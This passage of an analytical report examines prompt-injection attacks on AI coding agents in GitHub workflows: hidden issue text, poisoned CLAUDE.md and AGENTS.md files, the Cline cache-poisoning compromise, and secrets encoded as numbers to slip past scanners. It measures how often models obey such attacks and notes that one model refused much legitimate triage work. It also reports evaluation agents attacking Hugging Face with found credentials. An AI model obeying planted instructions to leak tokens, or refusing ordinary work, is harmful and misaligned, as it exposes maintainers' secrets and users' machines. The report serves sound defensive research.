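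Hidden text also weakens the argument that a person has approved what the agent does. Eykholt and colleagues hid instructions in an issue by placing them in a link with no visible text. The assistant's developers had told them that a user who tags an issue is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But a developer who reads only the displayed page can't consent to instructions the page doesn't show. GitHub's record of who applied the tag, or who assigned the issue in the Copilot attack, identifies the person who started the agent but not the author of the instructions it followed.

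In the IBM test, the researchers also took control of the environment where the assistant ran. The assistant could run only certain shell commands, but some of those could start other programs. From there the researchers could reach cloud storage that held copies of the repositories subscribed to the service, so one malicious issue could have exposed code from repositories other than the one where it was posted. The researchers worked in an isolated copy of the service and reported the flaws to its developers.

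### Default settings and lasting changes

Research by Novee Security, presented in August 2026 at the security conference Black Hat, suggests that these attacks do not depend only on careless settings, such as organisation-wide read access for an agent that answers strangers. Novee examined Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex in the vendors' own GitHub repositories. The vendors had shipped similar default configurations to customers, who could therefore have the same exposure, according to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*.

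With Claude Code, a planted issue let an attacker run code on the machine that ran the job, then read files and steal credentials for GitHub and Anthropic's model service. Anthropic released several patches and eventually assigned a CVE, whereas the vendors had not assigned one for Comment and Control. The flaw in Gemini CLI received the maximum severity score of 10, according to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*.

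Novee found a second way for data to leave Claude Code. An attacker could have the agent encode information in requests to a repository the attacker controlled on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data. A list of approved websites offers little protection if an attacker can open an account on one of them and see the requests that arrive.

eSecurity Planet also lists persistent hijacking through workflow files that the agent could change. Workflow files define a repository's automated jobs, and for an agent they may contain its standing instructions. If an attacker can get an agent to alter such a file, the effect can last after someone has closed the original issue. Later runs would then take the attacker's instructions from the project's own files, where a maintainer would expect to find legitimate ones.

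The table compares the demonstrations. The last column gives the condition on which each one most depends.

| Demonstration | Attacker's starting access | What the agent could reach | Where the output went | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP server | Can open a public issue | All repositories open to the user's token | Public pull request | One token for public and private repositories |
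| Comment and Control: Claude Code and Gemini CLI | Can open a pull request or issue | Secrets in the job's environment | Public comment or job log | Secrets in a job that reads outsiders' text |
| Comment and Control: Copilot | Can open an issue that a developer then assigns | Credentials of other programs in the job | Commit in a pull request | Text that the developer cannot see |
| GitLost | Can open a public issue | Private repositories across the organisation | Public comment | Wide read access for the job |
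| Azure DevOps | Can open a pull request in one project | Every project open to the reviewer | Comment on the attacker's pull request | Reviewer has more access than the attacker |
| Novee: Claude Code | Can open a public issue | Files and credentials on the job's machine | Requests to an outside site | Default settings that allow code execution |

### The Cline compromise

On 17 February 2026 someone used a stolen token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program on npm. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) is the company's account of the incident. Version 2.3.0 differed from the previous release only in an added script that installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on the user's machine. Cline published a corrected version and revoked the token about eight hours later.

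Unlike the demonstrations, the release affected users. The security company StepSecurity estimated that it was downloaded about 4,000 times, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Microsoft's threat intelligence team saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

#### A path through the triage agent

Cline added an agent to its repository on 21 December 2025 to sort and answer new issues. The agent ran on Claude and could run shell commands, and any GitHub user could trigger it by opening an issue. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan explains that the job placed the issue's title directly in the prompt. An attacker could therefore use the title to tell Claude to install a package of their choice, and the package's code would run during installation, before Claude could inspect it. Khan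 tested this first stage in a copy of the repository with his own API key, and Claude installed the package every time.

The job's workflow token could read the repository and write to issues but could not push code, and the only secret directly exposed was the key for Anthropic's model service. The tokens for publishing Cline were in a different job, which released a test version every night.

The two jobs shared a cache, a store of files that GitHub keeps so that jobs don't have to download them again. Code in the triage job could replace cached files that the nightly job used. When the nightly job loaded the altered files, the attacker's code would run with access to the publishing tokens. Those tokens could also publish Cline's regular releases, because two of the three services that distributed Cline tied tokens to the publisher instead of to a single product, and on npm Cline used one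 package for both kinds of release.

The triage agent's token did not allow publishing or even writing code, but the agent's job could influence another job that had both permissions. Assessing the token alone would not have revealed this danger.

#### A missed warning and a missed token

Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes. It also began to replace its publishing tokens, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The npm page Cline used to check its work showed no active tokens.

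On 10 February an anonymous person wrote to Khan, claiming to have Cline credentials that still worked for npm and OpenVSX, an extension marketplace. Khan forwarded the message to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked all its earlier tokens. But one token still worked, and six days later someone used it to publish version 2.3.0. Removing the agent had closed the likely way in, but it didn't invalidate a credential that someone had already taken.

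#### What the agent did

The evidence for the agent's role is circumstantial. Khan found unusual failures in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February. They showed a trace characteristic of a cache-tampering tool he had published, which suggests that someone had altered the cache. He wrote that it was unclear whether they had entered through the triage agent, although he considered that the most obvious path. After the unauthorised release, he wrote that the culprit was "presumably" the person who had exploited the same flaw.

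Rizwan's account describes the agent's vulnerability and then the use of the token, but doesn't identify an issue or agent run that connects the two. A record of Claude installing the attacker's package in Cline's own triage job would be much stronger evidence.

If the intruder did use the agent, the agent probably played a small part. Claude would have followed the instruction in the planted title and installed a package. Malicious code would then have altered the cache and stolen the tokens. Someone used one of those tokens to publish the release, and npm ran the added script on users' machines as it would for any package. These later steps used established techniques that work without a language model. The agent gave outsiders a way to run code where they would otherwise have had to compromise a maintainer or get a malicious change into the project.

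The sources also disagree about how to classify the release. Rizwan says that Cline delivered no malicious code, because OpenClaw is a legitimate program. The public vulnerability database OSV lists the package under "Malicious code in cline" in *MAL-2026-1380* (2026). Both descriptions fit the facts, since a legitimate program can still be installed without the user's permission. The harm was limited mainly because the intruder chose to install OpenClaw, when the token would have allowed a much more damaging release. Cline checked its releases from 21 December onwards and found no other unauthorised version.

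### Malware that prompts an agent

In August 2025, attackers published altered versions of packages for Nx, a tool for building software projects. Malware in the packages reportedly prompted AI tools already installed on developers' machines to look for secrets. The malicious code was therefore in place before it used the agent, whereas in Cline's case an agent may have let the malicious code in.

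Malware running under a developer's account can use her agent to search for secrets, even though it can generally read the same files itself. The agent's model can follow a general request and recognise a password in an unfamiliar configuration file, which a search for fixed formats can miss. The malware can also contain less search code, which may give security scanners less to detect.

The malware started the AI tool and gave it a request, as the developer would. This differs from indirect prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in a document for the agent to come across. Spotlighting, which marks outside content, would not help because the malicious text arrives as the user's own prompt. The request appears to come from the developer's account to the agent, the operating system and any service the agent contacts with her credentials.

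## How often such attacks are attempted and how often they succeed

A count published in November 2026 found 43 attempts to misdirect coding agents with planted text in about 143 million posts on GitHub. Success rates in tests range from zero to more than 80%, depending on the model, the software around it, where the attacker can plant text and what the developer asked the agent to do.

### A census of hidden text on GitHub

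Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub's web pages don't display but that an agent receives. The set included every public issue and pull request created between 1 June and 30 September 2026, about 95.1 million. The other 47.6 million or so came from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, and added comments and earlier months.

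Almost all hidden text in these places is in HTML comments, which are notes in a page's source that a browser does not show. After a filter removed routine markers left by bots and apps, about 4.9 million items (3.4%) still contained hidden text. Most of it had nothing to do with AI. A small language model screened these items and flagged 34,448, and a stronger model kept 13,141 of them.

The researchers then compared the hidden text with each repository's templates, the standard forms that GitHub copies into new issues and pull requests. In 7,890 items (60%), all of the hidden text came from a template, so the person who posted the item hadn't written it. The researchers reviewed the other 5,251 items by hand. A second reviewer independently labelled a sample of 243, and they resolved their disagreements through discussion.

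Manual review found that only 32 of the 1,019 remaining items that the stronger model had labelled as attacks were attacks. It also found 11 attacks among items that the model had put in a different category. The researchers also tried a keyword search on a month of posts, and 116 of the 123 matches they checked were false positives, often from people discussing or testing prompt injection.

The review left 2,281 items with hidden text addressed to AI, or 16 per million. Only 43 (2%) were attacks, which Nakibly and Babo define as text that tries to make another party's agent act against that party's interests. Another 345 restricted agents, for example by telling them not to edit a section meant for humans, or tried to expose them. In 374, the text steered what an agent wrote, for example by asking for code reviews in Japanese.

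The other 1,519 items (67%) came from projects coordinating their own agents. In one project, an agent posts a hidden claim on an issue so that other agents leave it alone. This practice grew from 1.9 to 10.1 items per million new issues and pull requests between June and September. Hidden instructions to agents are therefore usually legitimate, so finding one is only weak evidence of an attack.

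Attackers could also imitate these messages. In ten projects, the researchers found 47 hidden markers that recorded an approval, a change ready to merge or a skipped check. Anyone who can comment could type the same text. The researchers did not find an attack that copied a project's real marker, and they did not check whether the programs that read the markers verify who posted them.

### Targets and motives

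Of the 43 attacks, 19 tried to steal secrets, 16 tried to get the agent to do a side job for the attacker, and eight tried to change the agent's verdict, for example by having it mark an issue as already checked. One account posted 11 of the side-job attacks on a single day, all in its own repositories. These attacks told any agent working on an issue there to follow the account and star its projects.

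The overall rate is about one attack per 3.3 million items, but this is a poor measure of the risk to a particular project. Nineteen of the attacks were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the search company Elastic. Google's Gemini CLI repository alone received four. More than half addressed an agent that the project runs to sort issues, review code or carry out automated jobs. Nine named that agent's tools or output fields, so the attackers had probably read the project's workflow files first.

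One of the Gemini CLI attacks, from July 2026, looked like an ordinary bug report about API keys. It contained hidden instructions for the agent that finds duplicate issues, directing it to put an encoded copy of its workflow token where a later step of the job might publish it.

The census covers text, not agent runs, so it does not establish whether any of these attacks worked. The researchers did see an agent obey a harmless hidden request. A pull request template in the fleetdm/fleet repository asks agents to name their tool and model, and the agent did so in the pull request the researchers examined.

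On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact, and only one of the targeted projects had removed an attack. Maintainers had closed some of the issues, but agents can still read the text of a closed issue.

### What the count leaves out

The true number of attempts is higher, because the census covers only hidden text. It would have missed Comment and Control, which used a visible pull request title against Anthropic's review tool, and the flaw in Cline's triage agent, which involved a visible issue title. It also leaves out private repositories, code, commit messages and the files where projects keep standing instructions for agents.

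Comments are also poorly covered because they come only from GH Archive, which in August 2026 held about 2% of the issue volume in the full collection. The screening model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, may also have missed some attacks, which the researchers could not recover later. When Nakibly and Babo later replayed the attacks, Luna followed more of them than any other model did. For the screening, they had told Luna to treat the hidden text only as data, which reduces the chance that an attack manipulated the model into missing it but does not rule it out.

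Some of the 43 may be tests by security researchers. Several of the targeted projects pay rewards for reported flaws, and six of the 43 would have sent data to services that record incoming requests, which researchers often use to prove that an attack ran. A project that finds its token in such a service cannot tell whether a researcher or a thief sent it there. The census excludes 11 harmless tests that were clearly labelled as such, but it includes these six because the services could receive real secrets.

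The age of the accounts doesn't show whether researchers or criminals made the attempts. For the 35 attacks made from accounts that still existed, the median account was 2.8 years old at the time, which is consistent with both researchers and attackers with established identities. There were at least 43 attempts, but because researchers may have made some of them, the number made by criminals could be lower.

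### Replaying the 43 attacks

Nakibly and Babo tested whether the attacks could work by giving each one to five current models. Each model acted as the kind of agent the attack targeted and received the item's title and full text, including the hidden part. It could call tools to run a shell command, read a file, add labels or post a comment, but these were mock-ups that recorded the request without carrying it out. Each model gave only one response per attack.

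The researchers also ran every item with its HTML comments removed, for a total of 430 runs. They counted a model as complying only if it requested the injected action when the hidden text was present and not when it was removed. This excludes actions that the normal task would explain, such as listing a folder.

| Model | Followed the attack | Pointed out the attack | Gave no answer | Gave no answer with hidden text removed |
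|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 24 | 16 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 0 | 22 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 of 43 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 43 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, followed eight attacks (19%), one of them only in part. It followed four of the eight meant to change a verdict and four of the 19 meant to obtain secrets. In one case it called the attacker's web address and printed environment variables. Seven of the eight attacks it followed targeted triage agents. Teams tend to choose small, fast models for triage because the agent runs on every new issue.

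Claude Opus 5.5 followed none of the attacks, but it gave no answer to 22 of the 43 items. Refusing protects the token, but the legitimate task, such as labeling an issue or reviewing code, doesn't get done. An outsider could exploit this by adding suspicious text to a post so that the agent skips it. Opus still refused six of the 22 items after the researchers removed the hidden text, so something in the visible post probably triggered those refusals. Haiku and Sonnet often did the task and also pointed out the attack, which is better for the maintainer.

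No model complied once the HTML comments were removed. The test almost guaranteed this result, because the attack text was in the comments and the researchers treated anything a model did without them as normal behaviour. Removing comments still defends against this kind of attack, and GitHub does it for its Copilot cloud agent. It doesn't stop attacks in visible text, and it removes the hidden instructions that projects write for their own agents.

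The replay does not estimate how often attacks succeed against deployed agents. Many attacks take several steps, and a single response shows only the first. The researchers wrote short, typical system prompts, while real projects have their own prompts and safeguards, and some use older models. An attacker can also revise the text after a failure, which the replay did not allow.

A score of zero on the 43 attacks would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 8%, by a standard 95% confidence interval, if the attacks were independent trials. They were not fully independent, since 11 were nearly the same attack.

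### Tests in live repository jobs

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks in real GitHub jobs. For each run, the researchers created a temporary repository, planted the attack text, started the agent's workflow and checked the result on GitHub, such as whether a token had appeared in a comment. Some attacks tried to make a code review miss a planted flaw. A language model judged whether these attacks had succeeded, and the researchers checked every reported verdict.

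Researchers tried 11 attacks on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, with five runs for each combination of attack, workflow and model. Every agent was vulnerable to at least one serious attack. Whether an attack succeeded depended heavily on where the attacker put the malicious text.

Six of the nine models in the main comparison resisted every attempt to steal secrets or influence a review through the text of a pull request or issue. But seven of the nine followed the instructions in both attacks when the text was in a configuration file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which projects use to give agents standing instructions. An outsider can add or change one of these files in a pull request. When the review job downloads the proposed code, the agent loads the file as if the project's owner had written it, even though no one has approved the change.

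The researchers confirmed this by putting the same request for Google's API key in a pull request description and in the configuration file. The request failed in all five runs on each of three Gemini models when it was in the description, but succeeded every time when it was in the configuration file. For this test, however, they changed a setting in Google's published workflow so that jobs started by outsiders' pull requests would receive the project's secrets. The result applies only to projects that have made the same change.

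Whether an attack succeeded also depended on the model. In the same Anthropic workflow, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the instructions in both configuration-file attacks, while Claude Opus 4.7 followed neither. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also resisted both, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini model tested, followed both. Using a newer or stronger model therefore does not reliably prevent these attacks.

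#### What live tests can reveal

On GitHub, every combination of attack and model either succeeded in all five runs or failed in all five. Isbarov and colleagues calculate that, with so few runs, zero successes is consistent with a true success rate as high as 43.4%, and five successes with a true rate as low as 56.6%.

Researchers tried ten rewordings of each of two attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every version worked when placed in a configuration file and failed when placed in a pull request description. The wording seems to have mattered much less than the location.

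The platform may also affect whether an attack succeeds. The researchers ran two of the Claude Code attacks on GitLab and Hugging Face. A request for a token in the pull request description failed in all five runs on GitHub and GitLab but succeeded in all five on Hugging Face. They suspect that the Hugging Face agent gives such text the same authority as the project's own instructions, but they did not test this.

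Whether an attack succeeds can also depend on who starts the job. In one case, Claude moved a release label to unreviewed code and pushed the change in all five runs, but only when the researchers used the repository owner's account. When they tried again as an outsider, GitHub never started the job. Testing the model alone would have revealed a serious flaw, but not that outsiders couldn't exploit it.

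Simulations can also miss real flaws. The researchers compared their live results with those of three established tests that use simulated tools. Of the 69 cases compared, 14 had succeeded on GitHub. AgentDojo missed ten of those 14, and InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all of them. In many of the missed cases, the model followed the attack, but the simulated computer had no token to find. The replay of the GitHub attacks partly avoided this problem because it counted the actions the model attempted rather than their results.

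### How the developer's request changes the risk

In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept the attacks fixed and varied what the developer asked for. They added malicious code to the setup or test files of 20 real open-source projects. OpenAI's Codex, running on GPT-5.4, then worked on the projects with permission to take any action without asking. The researchers counted an attack as successful if a test server received a secret they had placed on the machine.

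The main experiment had 1,920 runs, covering four tasks, four ways of wording the request and three sets of extra instructions. The task made the largest difference:

- Running the tests led to a successful attack in 45.5% of runs.
- Setting up the project did so in 24.9%.
- Adding a feature did so in 14.8%.
- Fixing a bug did so in 8.6%.

The highest rate is 5.3 times the lowest (up to 4.5 times according to the paper's own summary). An agent fixing a bug may never run the poisoned file, but one running the whole test suite probably will. Agents also gave fewer warnings when running tests than when setting up the project, even when they had read the poisoned file. Zhu and colleagues suggest that agents inspect setup files for problems but treat test files as something to run.

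These rates are for attacks that used malicious code, which differ from prompt injection in the narrow sense because the agent did not have to mistake the code for an instruction. The developer had asked the agent to run the tests, and a person who ran them by hand would also have exposed the secret. An investigator who traced the request to its source would correctly identify the developer, although whoever altered the file caused the harm.

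The wording of the request had a weaker effect. The researchers tested request styles based on 635 real prompts from social media. Very short, vague requests reduced the odds of a successful attack by 29% compared with the standard wording. The researchers at one point attribute this to more thorough exploration, but their own example suggests the opposite, since the agent made 37 tool calls with the short prompt instead of 52 and stopped before it reached the poisoned tests. Attacks succeeded slightly more often when requests were full of typing errors, but the difference could be due to chance. The researchers chose these styles from 15 candidates because they stood out in a trial on part of the same benchmark, and choosing them this way tends to exaggerate differences.

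Extra security instructions led the agent to warn the developer more often but did not clearly reduce successful attacks. The warning often came after the malicious code had run and the secret had left the machine.

The researchers repeated part of the experiment with other agents. Running tests was the riskiest task in every case. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the attacks best overall. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, had a lower attack rate than Codex although both used GPT-5.4, so some of the difference came from the software around the model.

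### Ghostcommit

In an attack called Ghostcommit, the academic ASSET Research Group hid instructions in an image and mentioned the image in a project's AGENTS.md file, according to Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026). A coding agent could then follow the instructions during a later, unrelated task. A reviewer who reads only the text of a proposed change would not see the hidden instructions.

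NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* reports that researchers tested the same models in different coding tools. Cursor and Antigravity leaked secrets with several models, while Claude Code refused to carry out the attack with those same models. Human review, AI review of the text and scans for secrets all failed to stop the attack, partly because the agent wrote the stolen secrets as numbers.

In the live GitHub tests, replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Opus 4.7 in the same workflow stopped both configuration-file attacks. NSFOCUS, a security company, concludes that tool design matters more than model training, which may be true of Ghostcommit but goes too far as a general rule. The Ghostcommit result can't be compared with the percentages from other studies, because it shows which tools leaked secrets but not how often they did.

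### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The highest success rate comes from the 2025 paper *"Your AI, My Shell"*, in which Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested 314 attack texts in the rule files that coding editors load as project policy. Isbarov and colleagues report that up to 84% of the texts got GitHub Copilot or Cursor to run a malicious command. The table compares this rate with the newer results.

| Test | What the attacker controls | Agent or model | Trials | What counts as success | Result |
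|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule files (2025) | A rule file the project has adopted | Copilot and Cursor | 314 attack texts | Agent runs a malicious command | Up to 84% |
| Replay of GitHub attacks | Hidden text in an issue or pull request | Five models with mock tools | 43 attacks, one response each | Model requests the injected action | 19% for one model, 0% for four |
| Live jobs: issue or pull request text | Text of a post | Nine models | Two or four attacks per model, five runs each | Secret exposed, or review misses a flaw | Six models resisted all |
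| Live jobs: configuration file | A file in a pull request | Nine models | Two attacks per model, five runs each | Secret exposed, or review misses a flaw | Seven models followed both, two followed neither |
| Poisoned repositories | Any file in the repository | Codex with GPT-5.4 | 1,920 runs | Test server receives the secret | 8.6% to 45.5%, depending on the task |

The 84% and 19% in this table come from different kinds of tests, so the drop is not evidence that agents became safer between 2025 and 2026. The earlier attackers could write to a file that the agent was supposed to obey, while the attackers in the replay could only post an issue or pull request. The 2025 figure is also the highest in its study, and the replay used attacks that strangers had written for other agents.

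The definitions of success also differ. In the replay, a model's request for a token counts as a security failure, even if a real system would have blocked it. In the live tests, the same request would count only if the token appeared. Codex's 45.5% includes runs in which the agent did what the developer had asked and happened to execute malicious code.

Comparisons within a study are more informative because the researchers can change one thing and keep the rest the same. For example, they can move the same text from a pull request description to a configuration file, or run the same model in a different coding tool, and see what difference it makes.

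### The effect of repeated attempts

A low success rate offers less protection if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the result of one does not affect the next. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. After 300 attempts, that chance is about 95%.

If each attempt has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Attempts on a public repository take almost no effort, and the attacker may need only one success to get a token.

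But the attempts may not be independent. A 1% average could mean that one attack text in a hundred always works and the others never do. An attacker who picked one text at random and sent it 100 times would still have a 1% chance of success. The live GitHub tests looked somewhat like this, since repeated runs of the same attack always gave the same result. Rewording the attack didn't help either, so 100 variations in the same place might all fail for the same reason.

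An attacker who learns from failures, as Levi did with GitHub's guardrails, can do better than the formula predicts. If the attacker practises in a separate repository first, the target's maintainers won't see those failures.

Maintainers can lower the odds of a successful attack by noticing the first few attempts and blocking the account, or by switching off the agent. Failed attempts still cost them money, because the model has to process each post before refusing it. Isbarov and colleagues measured this with pull request descriptions of the maximum length, designed to run up the owner's bill. A refusal cost $0.32 and a full response $1.11, so 100 such pull requests would cost the project between $32 and $111.

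## Why sign-in and token records cannot show who gave the instruction

After a successful attack, the company has to work out where the instruction came from. Its sign-in and token records will lead to the developer, because the agent used her account. They would also lead to her if she had given the instruction herself, if the agent had acted without an instruction, or if a thief had used a copy of her token.

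### One commit with four possible histories

Suppose a company keeps the code for its booking software in a public GitHub repository. Someone opens an issue to report that the tests fail on a new version of the programming language. A developer at the company asks the coding agent on her laptop to fix it. Half an hour later, GitHub accepts a push made with her token. The commit corrects a line of the program but also changes the build file, so every later build will download an extra package from an outside website.

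Two weeks later, a colleague asks why the package is there. Four histories fit:

- The developer requested the change. She had used the package before and told the agent to add it.
- The issue text directed it. Whoever wrote the issue included an instruction to add the package, and the agent followed it.
- The agent chose it unprompted. It decided that the package was the quickest way to get the tests to pass, although nobody had mentioned it.
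- A thief used the token. The thief found it in a leaked settings file and pushed the commit from another computer, with a real fix for the issue so that the commit would look normal.

How the company should respond depends on who gave the instruction. If a thief has the token, the company has to revoke it at once. A new token won't help if the agent is following a stranger's instructions, so the company should look for other issues that person filed and check what else the agent did after reading them. If the developer wanted the package, there may be nothing to fix.

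The table compares what each system would record.

| Record | Developer requested it | Issue text directed it | Agent chose it | Thief used the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity provider | Her earlier sign-in | Same | Same | Same |
| Code host | A push by her account with her token | Same | Same | Same, though the client software may differ |
| Git commit | Her name, the changed lines and a message | Same | Same | Same if the thief enters her name, but perhaps without her signature |
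| Agent's session | Her request for the package, then the push | The issue text, then the push | The push, with no earlier mention of the package | No matching push |

Only the record of the agent's session differs between the three histories in which the agent made the push. Some companies can collect session records. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) describes a feed of the prompts, responses and tool calls from its Copilot agents. A later section covers how far session records can settle the question. Many investigations will start with the records in the other three rows, because companies already keep them for other purposes.

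### What the identity provider records

The identity provider recorded the developer's sign-in that morning, including the time and the service she wanted to use. It probably has no record of the push, because Git sent the token straight to GitHub, which checked it without contacting the provider. If she had created a long-lived token by hand, she could push for months while the provider recorded only her occasional sign-ins.

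A company's identity provider can also miss the moment when an agent gets its access. Aaron Parecki, who is responsible for identity standards at the identity provider Okta, describes in *Enterprise-Ready MCP* (2025) how an employee connects Anthropic's assistant Claude to a Google account at work. The employee first signs in to Claude through the company's provider. She then clicks a button in Claude that takes her to Google, which sends her back to the provider to sign in again. Google then asks her whether Claude may have access, and when she agrees, it issues a token to Claude.

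The identity provider (IdP) took part in both sign-ins but not in the last step, where Google granted the access. Parecki describes such connections as "happening behind the back of the IdP". SC Media reports in an article on his work that the administrator's log contains what looks like a routine sign-in. A few applications let their own administrators see which agents have access, but most don't, and the information is spread across separate applications. An administrator who checked only the provider's log might not know that an agent was involved.

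Parecki and others have developed Cross-App Access, an extension to OAuth that brings the provider into this step. The agent's software sends the provider proof of the employee's sign-in and requests access to a particular service on her behalf. The provider checks whether the company's administrator allows that connection. If so, it issues an intermediate token, which the agent's software exchanges at the service for an access token. The employee doesn't see a consent screen, and the administrator gets a record of which application received access to which service for which user.

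This fills a gap, but the provider still has no record of each later call. Okta's *Integrate Your Enterprise AI Tools with Cross App Access (XAA)* (2025) gives an example in which the intermediate token lasts five minutes and the access token lasts 24 hours. During those 24 hours, the agent sends its requests directly to the service. The service also keeps control of its own tokens. Atlassian, which makes project management software, still issues them itself after checking the provider's statement.

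Parecki (2026) counted 12 identity providers and 34 apps and MCP servers that supported Cross-App Access by November 2026, although the standard was still a draft. His employer, Okta, sells identity services and gains if companies route more connections through a provider. But anyone can check his description of the older process by following the same steps and seeing which system issues the token.

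If the developer's company had used this system for her agent, the provider could have confirmed that the agent had permission to reach GitHub. The provider wouldn't have received the issue text or her request to the agent.

### What the code host records

GitHub handled the push itself, so it recorded much more. According to GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization*, the entry for a push can include the account, the repository, the time, the credential's type and scopes, a description of the client software, and the protocol it used. The listed fields don't include the instruction behind the push. They don't include a network address either, so an investigator may have to find that in another log.

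GitHub keeps these Git events for only seven days. In the example, the colleague asked about the package after two weeks, so the entry would have been deleted unless the company had been copying the log to its own systems.

The entry also contains a hash of the token, which is a fixed-length value computed from it. If someone steals a token, the company can compute its hash and search the log for every event that used the token, as GitHub's *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise* explains. The log doesn't have to contain the token itself. GitHub announced this for Git events in *Authentication Metadata for Git Events* (2023), and it covers SSH keys as well as tokens.

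That search helps the company clean up after a theft, because it lists everything the thief might have done with the token on GitHub. But the developer, her agent and the thief all used the same token, so all their actions have the same hash, and the company would still have to work out who took each one. If the agent had its own token, its actions would at least have a different hash from the developer's (the next section covers separate identities for agents).

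A commentary in SC Media describes the same problem with sign-ins. When a company sends an agent through a sign-in process designed for people, the resulting events look like human sessions, and someone reading the audit log can't tell the agent's actions from the user's.

GitHub keeps better records for its own Copilot agents. Its *Audit log events for agents* lists three fields that mark the actor as an AI agent, identify the session and name the person who initiated the event. Commits also record who assigned the task. *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) explains that GitHub lists Copilot as the author of its cloud agent's commits and the person who assigned the task as co-author, and that each commit message links to the session.

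If the developer had used that agent, the colleague could have seen immediately that an agent wrote the change, and could then have opened the session. But the field for the initiating user would contain the developer's name whether the request for the package came from her or from the issue text.

### Author, committer, pusher and signature

A Git commit records an author and a committer, separately from GitHub's audit log. Git's *Viewing the Commit History* defines the author as the person who originally wrote the work and the committer as the person who last applied it. The two differ when, for example, a volunteer sends in a fix and a maintainer adds it to the project. On the developer's laptop, both names are normally hers, even when the agent makes the commit.

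Neither name proves who did anything. Git copies them from settings that anyone can edit on their own computer, and its documentation lists several ways to override them. The same page refers readers looking for authentication credentials to a different setting. The thief in the example could type in the developer's name and email address. The agent doesn't need to do even that, because Git fills in her name automatically.

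The pusher is the account whose credential the code host accepted. Git doesn't store the pusher in the commit, so someone with only a copy of the repository can't look it up. The host's record proves that someone or something presented a valid credential for the account. This is stronger evidence than the commit's author name because a thief would need the token to produce it, but it doesn't identify who was using the token.

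The pusher and author can also differ for ordinary reasons, such as when a developer pushes a branch that contains a colleague's commits. A mismatch is worth asking about, but it is weak evidence of an attack.

#### What a signature proves

A developer can also sign a commit. Her computer uses a private key to calculate a signature from the commit's contents, and GitHub checks the signature with the public key on her account. If the check succeeds, GitHub marks the commit "Verified". The mark is good evidence that nobody has altered the commit since it was signed and that whatever signed it could use her key.

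A coding agent on a developer's laptop can often use her signing key. Git can use an SSH agent both to sign commits and to authenticate pushes. GitHub's *About commit signature verification* says that a developer can use the same SSH key for authentication and signing. If she does, anything that can push with the key may also be able to sign with it.

GitHub recognises part of this problem. It labels some commits "Partially verified" when the author and committer are different people, because the committer's signature does not guarantee the author's consent. The label appears only if the author has turned on vigilant mode, an optional setting. It would not appear in the example, where the developer is both author and committer. GitHub would mark the commit "Verified" even if she had never seen the new line in the build file.

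A signature would be stronger evidence of her approval if the key worked only when she touched a physical device. Even then, she might touch it without reading the change. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, product manager Vivek Vuppala recommends that high-risk approvals require something the agent can't produce, such as a passkey tap. He also recommends recording what the person saw when they approved, which an ordinary commit signature doesn't do.

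GitHub checks a commit's signature when the commit arrives, saves the result, and doesn't check again if the developer later revokes the key. If a thief stole the signing key as well as the token, the thief's commits would keep their "Verified" label after the company revoked both. GitHub also saves the time of the check, which an investigator could compare with the date of the theft.

A commit can also lack a signature for an innocent reason. GitHub's "Rebase and merge" option for accepting a pull request creates modified copies of the commits, which GitHub can't sign with the developer's key.

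### Clues that point to theft

The thief in the example has the token but not the developer's laptop, which leaves several possible clues. The push may come from a network address she has never used. The thief may use a different version of Git from hers. If she signs every commit, an unsigned one would stand out. Her laptop may have been switched off at the time, or the agent's session may contain no push matching the one on GitHub.

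The client description, IP address and time in a record are not conclusive evidence of who gave an instruction. The client software supplies its own description, so a thief can copy the one the developer's software sends. An unfamiliar address may belong to the vendor of a hosted agent. Malware on the developer's laptop would use her normal address, as the altered Nx packages could have done in August 2025. An agent may also push code at three in the morning because she left it working overnight.

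Together, though, several such clues could give the company good reason to suspect theft. But even if it ruled out theft, they would do almost nothing to show whether the agent was following the developer, the issue text or its own plan. In all three cases, the same agent on the same laptop runs the same version of Git and sends the same token from the same address.

The user of a stolen credential may also be an agent. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in cybersecurity evaluations attacked Hugging Face. They found working credentials and shared access information with one another, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. Evidence that the owner didn't use a stolen credential therefore doesn't show that another person decided to use it.

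### How much a record changes the odds

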